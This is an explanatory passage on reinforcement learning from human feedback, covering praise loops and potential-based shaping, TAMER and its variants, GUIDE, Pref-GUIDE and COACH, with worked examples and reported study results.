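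One response is to limit the praise. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, worked out how large a reward can be before a loop of this kind pays. In the example, going back once and then finishing is worth γ(r + 4γ), where r is the praise for the forward step. This must be less than 4, so

r < 4(1 − γ²) / γ

which is 0.84 when γ is 0.9. A praise of 1 is just too much. The limit also shrinks with distance, because the value of reaching the goal is more heavily discounted. If the finish were another ten steps away, the limit would be 0.29, so praise that is harmless near the goal can trap the agent further out.

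Papudesi and Huber built such limits into a system for robot navigation. A person recommends moves, and each time she repeats a recommendation, the extra reward for that move gets closer to the upper limit without reaching it. The system has a matching lower limit because heavy penalties on every way out of an area can also trap a robot there. In a simulated building, one recommendation made the robot take a different route to its target. The adviser then recommended the reverse of that move, which could have sent the robot back and forth, but it returned to its original route and still reached the target. This demonstration used only two instructions and did not test how people would use the system.

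### Shaping that cancels out

Ng and colleagues found a form of extra reward that can't create a profitable loop, whatever its size. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. On every move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state of higher potential and loses reward for moving back. For example, the square next to the finish could have a potential of 2, the square behind it 1, and the finish 0. If γ is 1, stepping back from the square next to the finish gives −1 and stepping forward again gives +1, so the round trip adds up to zero.

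The cancellation works slightly differently when γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping back gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 and stepping forward gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Over an endless series of laps, the discounted total is −2. Finishing at once gives 0.9 × 0 − 2, which is also −2. In general, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the state where the agent started. This changes the total for every course of action by the same amount, so the best course of action is still the same.

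The theorem also shows that this is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, that is safe in every environment. Any other extra reward will change the best policy in some task, although it may be harmless in the one at hand.

The potential lets the agent learn faster. In the ten-junction example, it could be the number of junctions passed, so the agent would earn a point at the first correct exit instead of waiting until the tenth. For a Q-learning agent with a table, adding the potential-based reward has the same effect as starting each entry at Φ(s) instead of zero. An agent with the added reward and an agent with those starting values make identical corrections after every step. They also make the same choices, because Φ(s) is the same for all the actions in a state. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of the values, which the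 agent gradually revises with experience.

This creates two problems for a human trainer. First, people don't naturally produce a signal of this form. A trainer who had given four points for the first four junctions would have to take all four back when the agent chose the wrong exit at the fifth. Second, the trainer has no control over the goal, because the optimal policy can't change. If two exits at a junction are equally good according to the task's reward, no potential will make the agent prefer the one she wants once learning is complete. Papudesi and Huber's looser limits let the adviser choose the route but not the destination.

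### From states to actions

A potential over states can express "this is a good place to be", but a person at a button usually means "that was a good thing to do". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave potentials to pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The learned values are therefore too low by that amount, and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses.

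Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4, and mistaken advice gives them potentials of 0 and 3. Both learned values start at zero, so after adding the potentials, the agent compares 0 with 3 and follows the advice. With enough experience, the learned values become 5 and 1. Adding the potentials now gives 5 and 4, so the agent picks the better action. Advice can therefore speed up or delay finding the right action, but bad advice doesn't prevent it.

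The adviser still has to supply potentials, though, whereas a trainer supplies approval. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to derive one from the other. For the extra reward to equal the trainer's signal H, the potential must satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for an action value when the reward is −H, so the agent can learn Φ in a second table while it learns the task in the first. Once Φ has converged, the agent receives exactly the reward the trainer gave, even if she wasn't thinking in terms of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that because Φ started at zero, the agent had nothing to add back when choosing an action, and so the guarantee still held.

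That would have been close to ideal, because a person could press the buttons as she liked without any risk to the task. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the proof was wrong. The agent has to add back the potential's current value when it acts, and by then that value is no longer zero.

The earlier loop shows the mistake. With γ at 0.9 and praise of 1 for each step forward, the potential settles at −4.74 for stepping back and stays at 0 for finishing. The agent learns that stepping back is worth 4.74 and finishing is worth 4, so it keeps circling. If it adds the potentials to these values, they become 0 and 4, and it finishes. But this correction removes the trainer's praise along with the error, and Behboudian and colleagues found that the corrected method no longer helped the agent learn faster. They proposed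 an agent that learns from the task's reward alone and uses the advice only to choose actions, with a weight that shrinks to zero.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee for reward shaping assumes a fixed potential, while in current systems both the learner and the feedback it receives keep changing. Researchers do not yet know how quickly the shaping signal can change without making learning unstable.

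### How far ahead to look

Based on the table of loop values, a different remedy may be to lower the discount factor and leave the praise as it is. With γ at zero or 0.5, the agent in that example finishes.

Knox and Stone ran experiments on how far ahead an agent should look when the human's approval is its only reward. The danger of loops is then greater, because there is no task reward to lead the agent to the goal. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for every step in the right direction, including the last. From the square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while circling is still worth γ / (1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62.

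*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) named this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to the bias towards praise. The agents in the study built a model of the trainer's rewards and planned with it, using different discount factors. In tasks that ended when the agent reached a goal, they needed low discount factors to do what the trainer intended. Najar and Chetouani point out that Dorigo and Colombetti had already set the discount factor γ to zero in 1994, treating each signal as an immediate judgement of the action. TAMER, another earlier system described in the next section, does the same.

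This works because a trainer's approval already takes the future into account. She praises the kitchen robot for picking up the spoon, for example, because she knows the batter will need stirring. An agent that adds up later approval counts that future twice.

However, an agent that considers only the next signal learns which actions the trainer liked but not what goal they served. It therefore needs her opinion, or a good guess at it, in every state it might reach. If something blocks the usual path, it can't use the goal to work out another.

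Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found that an agent could safely plan ahead after a small change to the task, which is to let it continue past the goal, for example by returning the agent to a starting position. Finishing then no longer ends the praise. Suppose the agent in the two-square example goes back to the rear square after each finish, and γ is 0.9. An agent that keeps finishing earns 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10, while one that circles earns 1 on every second step, for a total of 4.74.

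Adding a positive constant to every reward favours longer runs when a task can end, but adds the same total to every policy when it can't. Generous praise for everything therefore doesn't distort the agent's choices in a task that never ends, because only the differences between rewards matter.

People successfully trained agents that valued future reward on tasks converted in this way. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015), a longer account covering six experiments, reports that valuing future reward also helped the agents understand the task as a whole better.

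These agents updated their estimate for every state in regular sweeps, which is practical only if there are few states. When Knox and Stone updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, generous praise caused problems again, even in tasks that never ended. This is probably because the agent learns the value of praised moves nearby before it learns the value of the distant goal, and then has little reason to leave. Agents in larger tasks usually have to concentrate on nearby states, so making a task continuous doesn't by itself make it safe for them to look ahead.

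## TAMER: predicting what the trainer will approve

If a trainer's approval already takes the future into account, an agent can learn to predict that approval and take the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't need to treat approval as a reward and add it up over time. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes such a method, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).

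### How the agent learns

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has one key for approval and one for disapproval. Pressing a key several times makes the signal stronger. The agent keeps a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal for taking action a in state s. Each time step has four parts:

1. The agent adds up the key presses since the last step to get a number, h.
2. If h is not zero, the agent compares it with the prediction for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
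3. The agent observes the new state.
4. It predicts the approval for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Fitting a model to labelled examples is ordinary supervised learning, so the designer can choose among many standard techniques. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f, where f is a list of features describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights. The adjustment in the second part is then

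w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

One test was Tetris, in which shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The agent describes each placement by how it changes the board, for instance by how many holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them) it adds. Suppose all the weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the trainer presses the disapproval key once after a placement that adds two holes. The error is −1, so the weight for holes changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. Leaving the other features aside, the model now predicts −0.2 for any placement that adds one hole and 0 for any that adds none, so the agent avoids holes even on boards it has never seen.

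The update is close to an ordinary value update without the term for future reward. Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The main changes are to set the discount factor to zero, replace the reward with h, skip the update when h is zero, and always take the action with the highest value.

The agent skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, so silence doesn't count as a judgement. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because she is satisfied. In either case the agent keeps using its current model, so she can leave once it behaves well.

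The agent also doesn't explore randomly. If it keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, her disapproval lowers the prediction for that action until another action has the highest prediction, and the agent tries that instead. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action, because she has no reason to steer the agent towards it.

The agent acts correctly as long as its predictions put the actions in the right order, even if the predicted values are inaccurate. These values usually stay well short of the trainer's real level of approval, because she gives few signals and each one adjusts the predictions only slightly. TAMER doesn't use the task's own reward, so the trainer alone decides what the agent learns, within the limits of what the model can represent, and she can change her mind later.

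### Which action did she mean?

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit-assignment problem. The trainer considers what an action will lead to and responds shortly after it, so the feedback directly labels recent behaviour. The agent only has to work out which of its last few actions the feedback was for.

In effect, the trainer does the credit assignment herself, so the argument holds only as far as she can foresee an action's results. If part of the agent's behaviour is hidden from her, or if the results arrive long after the action, she has to guess or wait. A weak chess player watching a game can't tell at move ten which moves will lead to a loss at move forty. Knox and Stone acknowledge that TAMER might need changes for tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results.

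A trainer takes time to press a key. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. But in Mountain Car, the other test task, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it takes several actions before the trainer can react to one. The agent therefore divides each feedback signal among recent steps, weighting each step by the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

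For Mountain Car, they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A step's credit is the share of that 0.4-second range that falls within the step. If a signal arrives exactly at the end of a step, the last four steps get these credits:

| Step | Time before the signal (seconds) | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
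| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds up the results and adjusts the model once. Suppose the car accelerated left during the two older steps and right during the two newer ones, and the trainer pressed the approval key. If the model had one feature for each direction, left would count for 0.75 and right for 0.25, so the weight for left would rise three times as much. If she was praising the switch to the right, the agent would wrongly credit left more than right. Knox and Stone expected such errors to do little harm, because the credit still goes to recent events.

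The calculation also assumes that people judge only what has already happened, but many participants in the kitchen experiment had used praise to suggest the next action. Knox and Stone told their trainers not to respond to an action they expected but had not yet seen.

### Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

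| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games played to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The cross-entropy method and the genetic algorithm are policy-search methods, which play many games with one set of weights before deciding which set to try next. The cross-entropy method learned nothing in its first 100 games and the genetic algorithm nothing in its first 500, but both eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. A program that can play thousands of games therefore does far better without a trainer, who is most useful when the number of games must be limited, as it would be for a robot that wears out.

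The figure of three games measures sample efficiency and leaves out part of the trainer's effort. Each trainer had two practice runs, and only the third run counted. The agent started afresh in that run, but the trainer had already practiced. The total time was still modest, since the instructions for participants from outside computer science estimated about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session.

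The agent also started with a lot of human knowledge. It described the board with 22 hand-made features from earlier research, including the height of each column, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. A separate routine listed every legal final position for a piece, so the agent never had to steer one. The trainers only had to teach the agent how to weigh the features. Other Tetris learners had similar help, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

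Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The features can't fully explain this limit, because some of the much stronger programs used the same ones. In *TAMER*, an earlier account of the experiment, Knox and Stone (2008) suspected that the problem was making a small, fixed-size adjustment after each signal, a method that had also failed for Q-learning and Sarsa in Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might be able to describe a good policy but not reproduce a person's approval.

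### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent loses one point per time step, so the best policy is the one that reaches the top fastest. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. Computer science students in the study first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-perfect run, so they knew more about the task than someone who could only judge the agent's driving.

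The researchers compared the TAMER agents with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each correction over recent steps. They tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent to do well over 3 episodes and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode agent for about five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. TAMER's advantage was much smaller than in Tetris, probably because Sarsa(λ) already learns Mountain Car quickly.

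Results varied with the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. Ranking trainers by their results also picks out lucky and unlucky runs, so the trainers may differ less in skill than these results suggest. A background in computer science doesn't explain the differences, because the four trainers without one did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

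### Eight ways to bring the reward back

TAMER agents learned fast and then levelled off, whereas agents that learned from reward started slowly but often ended up better. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both advantages with an approach they called TAMER+RL. They took the approval models produced by two of the nineteen Mountain Car trainers, one typical and one the best of the group. They held these models fixed and used each to guide a Sarsa(λ) agent in eight ways, in runs of 500 episodes.

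| Method | What the agent does with Ĥ | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds Ĥ to the task's reward, with a shrinking weight | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Extra feature | Includes Ĥ among the features used to estimate Q | Worse than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Starting values | Trains Q to match Ĥ before learning begins | No consistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Adds Ĥ to Q whenever it uses Q, including in updates | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
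| Extra action | Adds "do what Ĥ favours" to the list of actions | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| Action biasing | Adds Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action, with a shrinking weight | Best with both models |
| Control sharing | Does what Ĥ favours with a probability that shrinks | Second best with both models |
| Potential | Uses the highest Ĥ in each state as that state's potential | Little effect |

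The winner, action biasing, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

and reduces β by 2% after every episode. Suppose the agent has learned that one action is worth 4 and another is worth 5, but the trainer mistakenly prefers the first, so that Ĥ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. If β starts at 1, the agent compares 5 with 4 and follows the trainer. The two totals are equal when β is 0.5, which it falls below after 35 episodes. From then on, the agent takes the better action. Her mistake delayed it, but the Q values come only from the task's reward, so there is no error in them to unlearn.

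The potentials here rate states rather than actions, which may explain their weak result. Knox and Stone concluded that the trainers' signals contained information about actions but little about states. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use judgements of states.

The starting values of Q also mattered. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every action's value started too high, because the value of each action falls once the agent tries it, which leads the agent to try the others. With a trainer's model, high starting values push the agent towards actions the trainer disapproves of. The agent first takes the actions she favours, and as their values fall towards the true ones, the untried actions look better. Almost every combination worked better when the values started low.

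In the 2010 work, human training ended before the agent began to learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) let the trainer step in at any time, so the weight on Ĥ had to be able to rise as well as fall. The agent records where the trainer has recently given feedback and gives Ĥ more weight in those and similar situations. When the trainer stops giving feedback, the weight gradually falls everywhere.

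Two of the researchers acted as trainers, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes and stopping ten episodes later. Action biasing did better than Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting points. Reward shaping also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the training ending and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues traced the collapse to the way Sarsa(λ) carries value backwards from later steps. The longer the agent learned, the more of the predicted future approval it added to each action's value, which is the double counting that TAMER avoids.

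In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone retested the four most successful methods on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both. Reward shaping, the method most often suggested in the literature, made no significant difference to pole balancing. They concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with the updates to Q.

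The experiments support this conclusion for two small tasks and one family of learning algorithms. The evidence on stepping in during learning is weaker because the trainers were the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. The 2012 study also had only three training sessions per condition.

The versions with a shrinking weight also give the trainer less control, because the task's reward determines the final behaviour. The trainer can choose the goal only with TAMER on its own.

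### Learning from the screen

For about its first eight years, TAMER depended on someone describing the task in a few well-chosen numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling, with screen images as input. The player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins.

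The input consists of the two most recent images, or 51,200 numbers. A person can't give enough feedback in a few minutes to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers trained most of it beforehand. They recorded screens from random play and trained one network to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers and another to rebuild the images from those numbers. They then kept the first network fixed and used the trainer's feedback only to train a small network that predicts approval for each action from the 100 numbers.

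The agent also stored every signal with the actions it might refer to, and kept learning from these stored examples throughout the session. The original TAMER used each signal only once.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training an agent for 10 minutes and then trained a new one for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them, and the agents' average score had passed that of a professional game tester. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Several deep reinforcement learners of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

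The result shows that people can teach a skill beyond their own level, because judging a throw is easier than making one. But the trainers had played only two games, so their scores were not hard to beat. Bowling was also the only game Warnell and colleagues tested.

The researchers' delay model gave equal weight to every step from about 0.2 to 4 seconds before the trainer's signal. In a small additional comparison, agents did worse with a distribution that gave most of the credit to the last second. The researchers thought this was probably because trainers tended to wait to see how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the action that mattered. With equal weights and 20 images per second, one key press applies the same judgement to about 76 steps, although only a few of them decided the throw. So the credit-assignment problem returned when trainers waited for the result before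 judging. A window of a few seconds and repeated throws were enough to solve it in Bowling, but would not be enough in a task where results took minutes to appear.

In 2018, Arakawa and others published DQN-TAMER, which combines the deep version of TAMER with the task's reward. One network learns action values from the reward, while a second learns to predict approval. The agent's policy is a weighted average of the two networks' policies. Zhang and colleagues described this method in their 2019 survey and considered it an open question how best to combine the two signals.

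### Continuous feedback

Trainers who press keys give the agent only occasional feedback, with few possible values. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers instead moved a mouse pointer over a scale, which gave the agent a rating at every step. Because the pointer always has a position, the researchers could assume a fixed delay and match each rating to the action taken that much earlier, without dividing credit among several actions.

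GUIDE treats the rating as a reward and adds it to the task's own reward. This is reward shaping, the weakest of the four methods in the 2012 comparison, but the researchers chose it because it works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It may also have been safer in their tasks than in Mountain Car with key presses. In one task, an agent searches a maze for treasure, gaining 10 points for finding it and losing 1 point per step. If ratings run from −1 to 1, constant full approval only cancels the penalty for each step, so the agent can't gain reward by wandering in circles.

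While the person gives ratings, a separate network learns to predict them. This network is the same kind of model as TAMER's Ĥ, but after the person leaves, the agent continues to learn by using the network's predictions as rewards.

The study had 50 participants with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. Most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten, often including the designers. The three tasks were a version of Bowling, the treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, all with images as input. With 10 minutes of human feedback, success rates rose by up to 30%, depending on the task, compared with learning from the task's reward alone. Participants had to keep rating the agent throughout.

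Ji and Chen (2025) report in *Pref-GUIDE* that agents still did much better when their trainer had scored well on certain cognitive tests. Knox and Stone had supposed in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not studied it. Ji and Chen reused the ratings from the 50 participants to test this. They grouped similar stretches of behaviour and found that the same person often rated similar stretches very differently, most clearly in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. This fits a gradual change in standards, though careless ratings would produce a similar pattern.

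A network that has to predict such ratings gets contradictory examples. Pref-GUIDE therefore turns the ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. Differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties. The network then learns a reward r such that the probability of the person preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

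exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Suppose a trainer rates two moves 0.6 and 0.2 early in the session, then rates the same moves 0.1 and −0.3 later, when she expects more. The first move is rated higher both times, so the change in her standards no longer affects what the network learns from the comparison. However, comparisons over five seconds can't correct for inattention. With one person's ratings, the method improved on GUIDE only when the feedback was good.

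Ji and Chen got more reliable results by training a separate reward network for each participant and deciding each comparison by a vote across the networks. On the harder tasks, agents that continued learning from this combined reward did better than agents with a detailed reward function designed by experts. Voting works here because all the participants wanted the agent to do the same thing. If one trainer wanted something different, the others would outvote her.

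## COACH and policy shaping: feedback as a judgement of the current policy

TAMER learns one level of approval for each action in each state, which makes sense if the trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback policy-independent. With policy-dependent feedback, the trainer instead judges an action against what the agent usually does.

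### The same step, judged differently

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested which description fits people better. They recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants knew which kind of dog they had and saw examples of each before they started. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

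Each participant watched three runs. The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. In the third run every dog took the detour, and the groups differed only in what they had seen before. These were the ratings for the first step of that run:

| Route in the first two runs | Route in the third run | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green | Detour | 9.8 | 24 |
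| Detour | Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | Detour | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies, including the one on Cobot, had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group tended to praise a step that the others tended to punish.

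### Why the advantage fits

The advantage of an action also depends on the agent's current policy. Suppose that walking through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The advantage of each route is then its value minus the value of what the dog usually does:

| What the dog usually does | Advantage of going through the green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest permitted route |
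|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the green | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Takes the detour | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Takes the shortest permitted route | −10 | −4 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues connect this to three strategies from behaviour analysis, the study of how to train animals and people with rewards and punishments. With *differential feedback*, the trainer responds more strongly to bigger improvements, as in the top row, where the shortest route earns 10 and the detour 6. With *diminishing returns*, she gradually stops praising a good action as the agent adopts it, just as the action's advantage falls to zero. In the third, she praises a second-best action while it is an improvement and criticises it later, as in the detour column, where the advantage falls from 6 to −4. This guides the agent even when it is far from the best behaviour.

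The experiment only partly supports this account. A dog that always takes the detour should get a rating of zero for taking it again, but these dogs got the lowest average rating. Participants may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two runs of criticism, or may have wanted to push it towards the shorter route. The results are better evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour than that it equals the advantage.

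### The COACH update

In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is the part that estimates the advantage. COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the trainer in the critic's place. (Corrective COACH, in which the teacher says which way to change an action, is a different method.) Her feedback f replaces the advantage in the policy-gradient update:

w ← w + α f ∇ ln π(a | s)

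For example, suppose the agent has a preference for each of four actions, all starting at zero, and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(preference). Each action then has a probability of 0.25. If the trainer gives +1 and α is 0.5, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and each of the others falls by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The chosen action's probability rises to about 0.35. If she gives −1 instead, it falls to about 0.17. If she gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy stays the same, so she can stop giving feedback without undoing what she has taught.

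MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence argument rests on a known theorem about policy gradients. The update follows the direction that most increases the agent's expected reward if, on average, f equals the action's value Q or differs from it by the same amount for every action in a state. Adding 1 to every rating in a state changes the average update by Σ π(a | s) ∇ ln π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A trainer who is equally generous to every action in a state therefore doesn't bias the policy, as long as each signal applies only to the action it judges.

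The advantage is Q minus an amount that depends only on the state, so feedback equal to the advantage meets this condition. COACH then converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But to give exactly this feedback, the trainer would need to know how likely the agent is to choose each action, which in practice she has to estimate by watching it.

### Delay and eligibility traces

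The version of COACH that runs in real time has to deal with slow and infrequent feedback. To allow for reaction time, it applies each signal to what the agent was doing d steps earlier. It also lets the signal affect actions before that, through an *eligibility trace*, which is a running record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇ ln π(a | s)

w ← w + α f e

Here a and s are the action and state from d steps ago. The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older actions lose credit. When λ is 0, only the action a gets credit.

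The trainer can choose between several traces. MacGlashan and colleagues used two on a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary praise and criticism, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still received 83% of the credit given to the latest one. This let the trainer reward a whole sequence of behaviour with one press.

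### Three feedback rules

To see how much the type of feedback matters, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a small grid with simulated feedback. The agent had to get from one corner to another without crossing the six cells between them. They tried three feedback rules and ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback rule | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
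| +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly with λ = 0; learned reasonable behaviour with λ = 0.9, but more slowly than Q-learning |
| The same, plus 1 for each action that matches an optimal policy | Failed | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| The action's advantage under the learner's current policy | Did poorly for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first, then typically came close to COACH; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

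Q-learning failed under the second rule because of the praise loops described earlier. COACH avoids them when λ is zero, because it never adds up later approval.

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH worked with all three rules, although it needed a trace when the reward came only at the end. The result for the third rule doesn't show how well human trainers would do, because a program calculated the exact advantage from the learner's policy, which they can't do.

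### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could go forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing. The researchers designed image features to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, and one of them trained the robot with a game controller. It learned five behaviours:

- going to the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
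- backing away from a nearby ball and turning away from a distant one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- going to the cylinder

Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in parts. To make the robot go back and forth, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then to do the same with the cylinder. To teach it to go to the cylinder, the trainer lured it there with the ball and then gave the +4 reward. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

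TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the two taught in parts. It couldn't apply one reward to a long sequence, and it tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

The researchers set up a case where praise caused the forgetting. The trainer used many rapid button presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it moved forward. Suppose the model predicted approval of 10 for staying and 6 for moving. A single press is worth 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for staying drops to 5.5, below the 6 for moving. In TAMER, praise can therefore act as criticism if it is less than the model predicted, whereas in COACH any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

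One trainer who knew the algorithm taught all five behaviours, so the training times are those of an expert. The experiment compared COACH only with TAMER on its own. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), it was still unclear how COACH compared with other versions of TAMER, such as TAMER+RL.

### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-made image features with a neural network that learns from screen images. As with Deep TAMER, they trained most of the network beforehand, on 10,000 images from random behaviour, and let human feedback change only the last layers.

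They made two other main changes. The first was to have the agent store each signal with up to ten steps that led to it, and learn from these stored windows repeatedly. A correction factor accounts for changes in the policy since then by giving an action more weight if the agent is now more likely to take it. But it doesn't update the trainer's judgement. If the trainer praised a detour when it was an improvement, the stored praise still favours the detour after the agent has found a better route, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback refers to the current policy.

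The second change adds a term to the update that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so a few signals are enough to change which action is most probable. The agent always takes the most probable action, so the trainer soon sees it respond. The theory requires the agent to choose randomly according to the probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues thought that a trainer couldn't judge an erratic agent.

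To test the method, two of the researchers trained an agent in the video game *Minecraft*, slowed to a fifth of its normal speed to give them time to react. They trained it to find a gold block in a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals.

Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On patrol, it stopped often and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH occasionally cut across the room, but nearly always recovered. The original COACH, using the same pre-trained image features, did not learn either task reliably and sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

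The patrol shows why someone might train an agent without a reward function. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded at each corner and penalised for crossing the middle would wait at one corner and collect its reward there.

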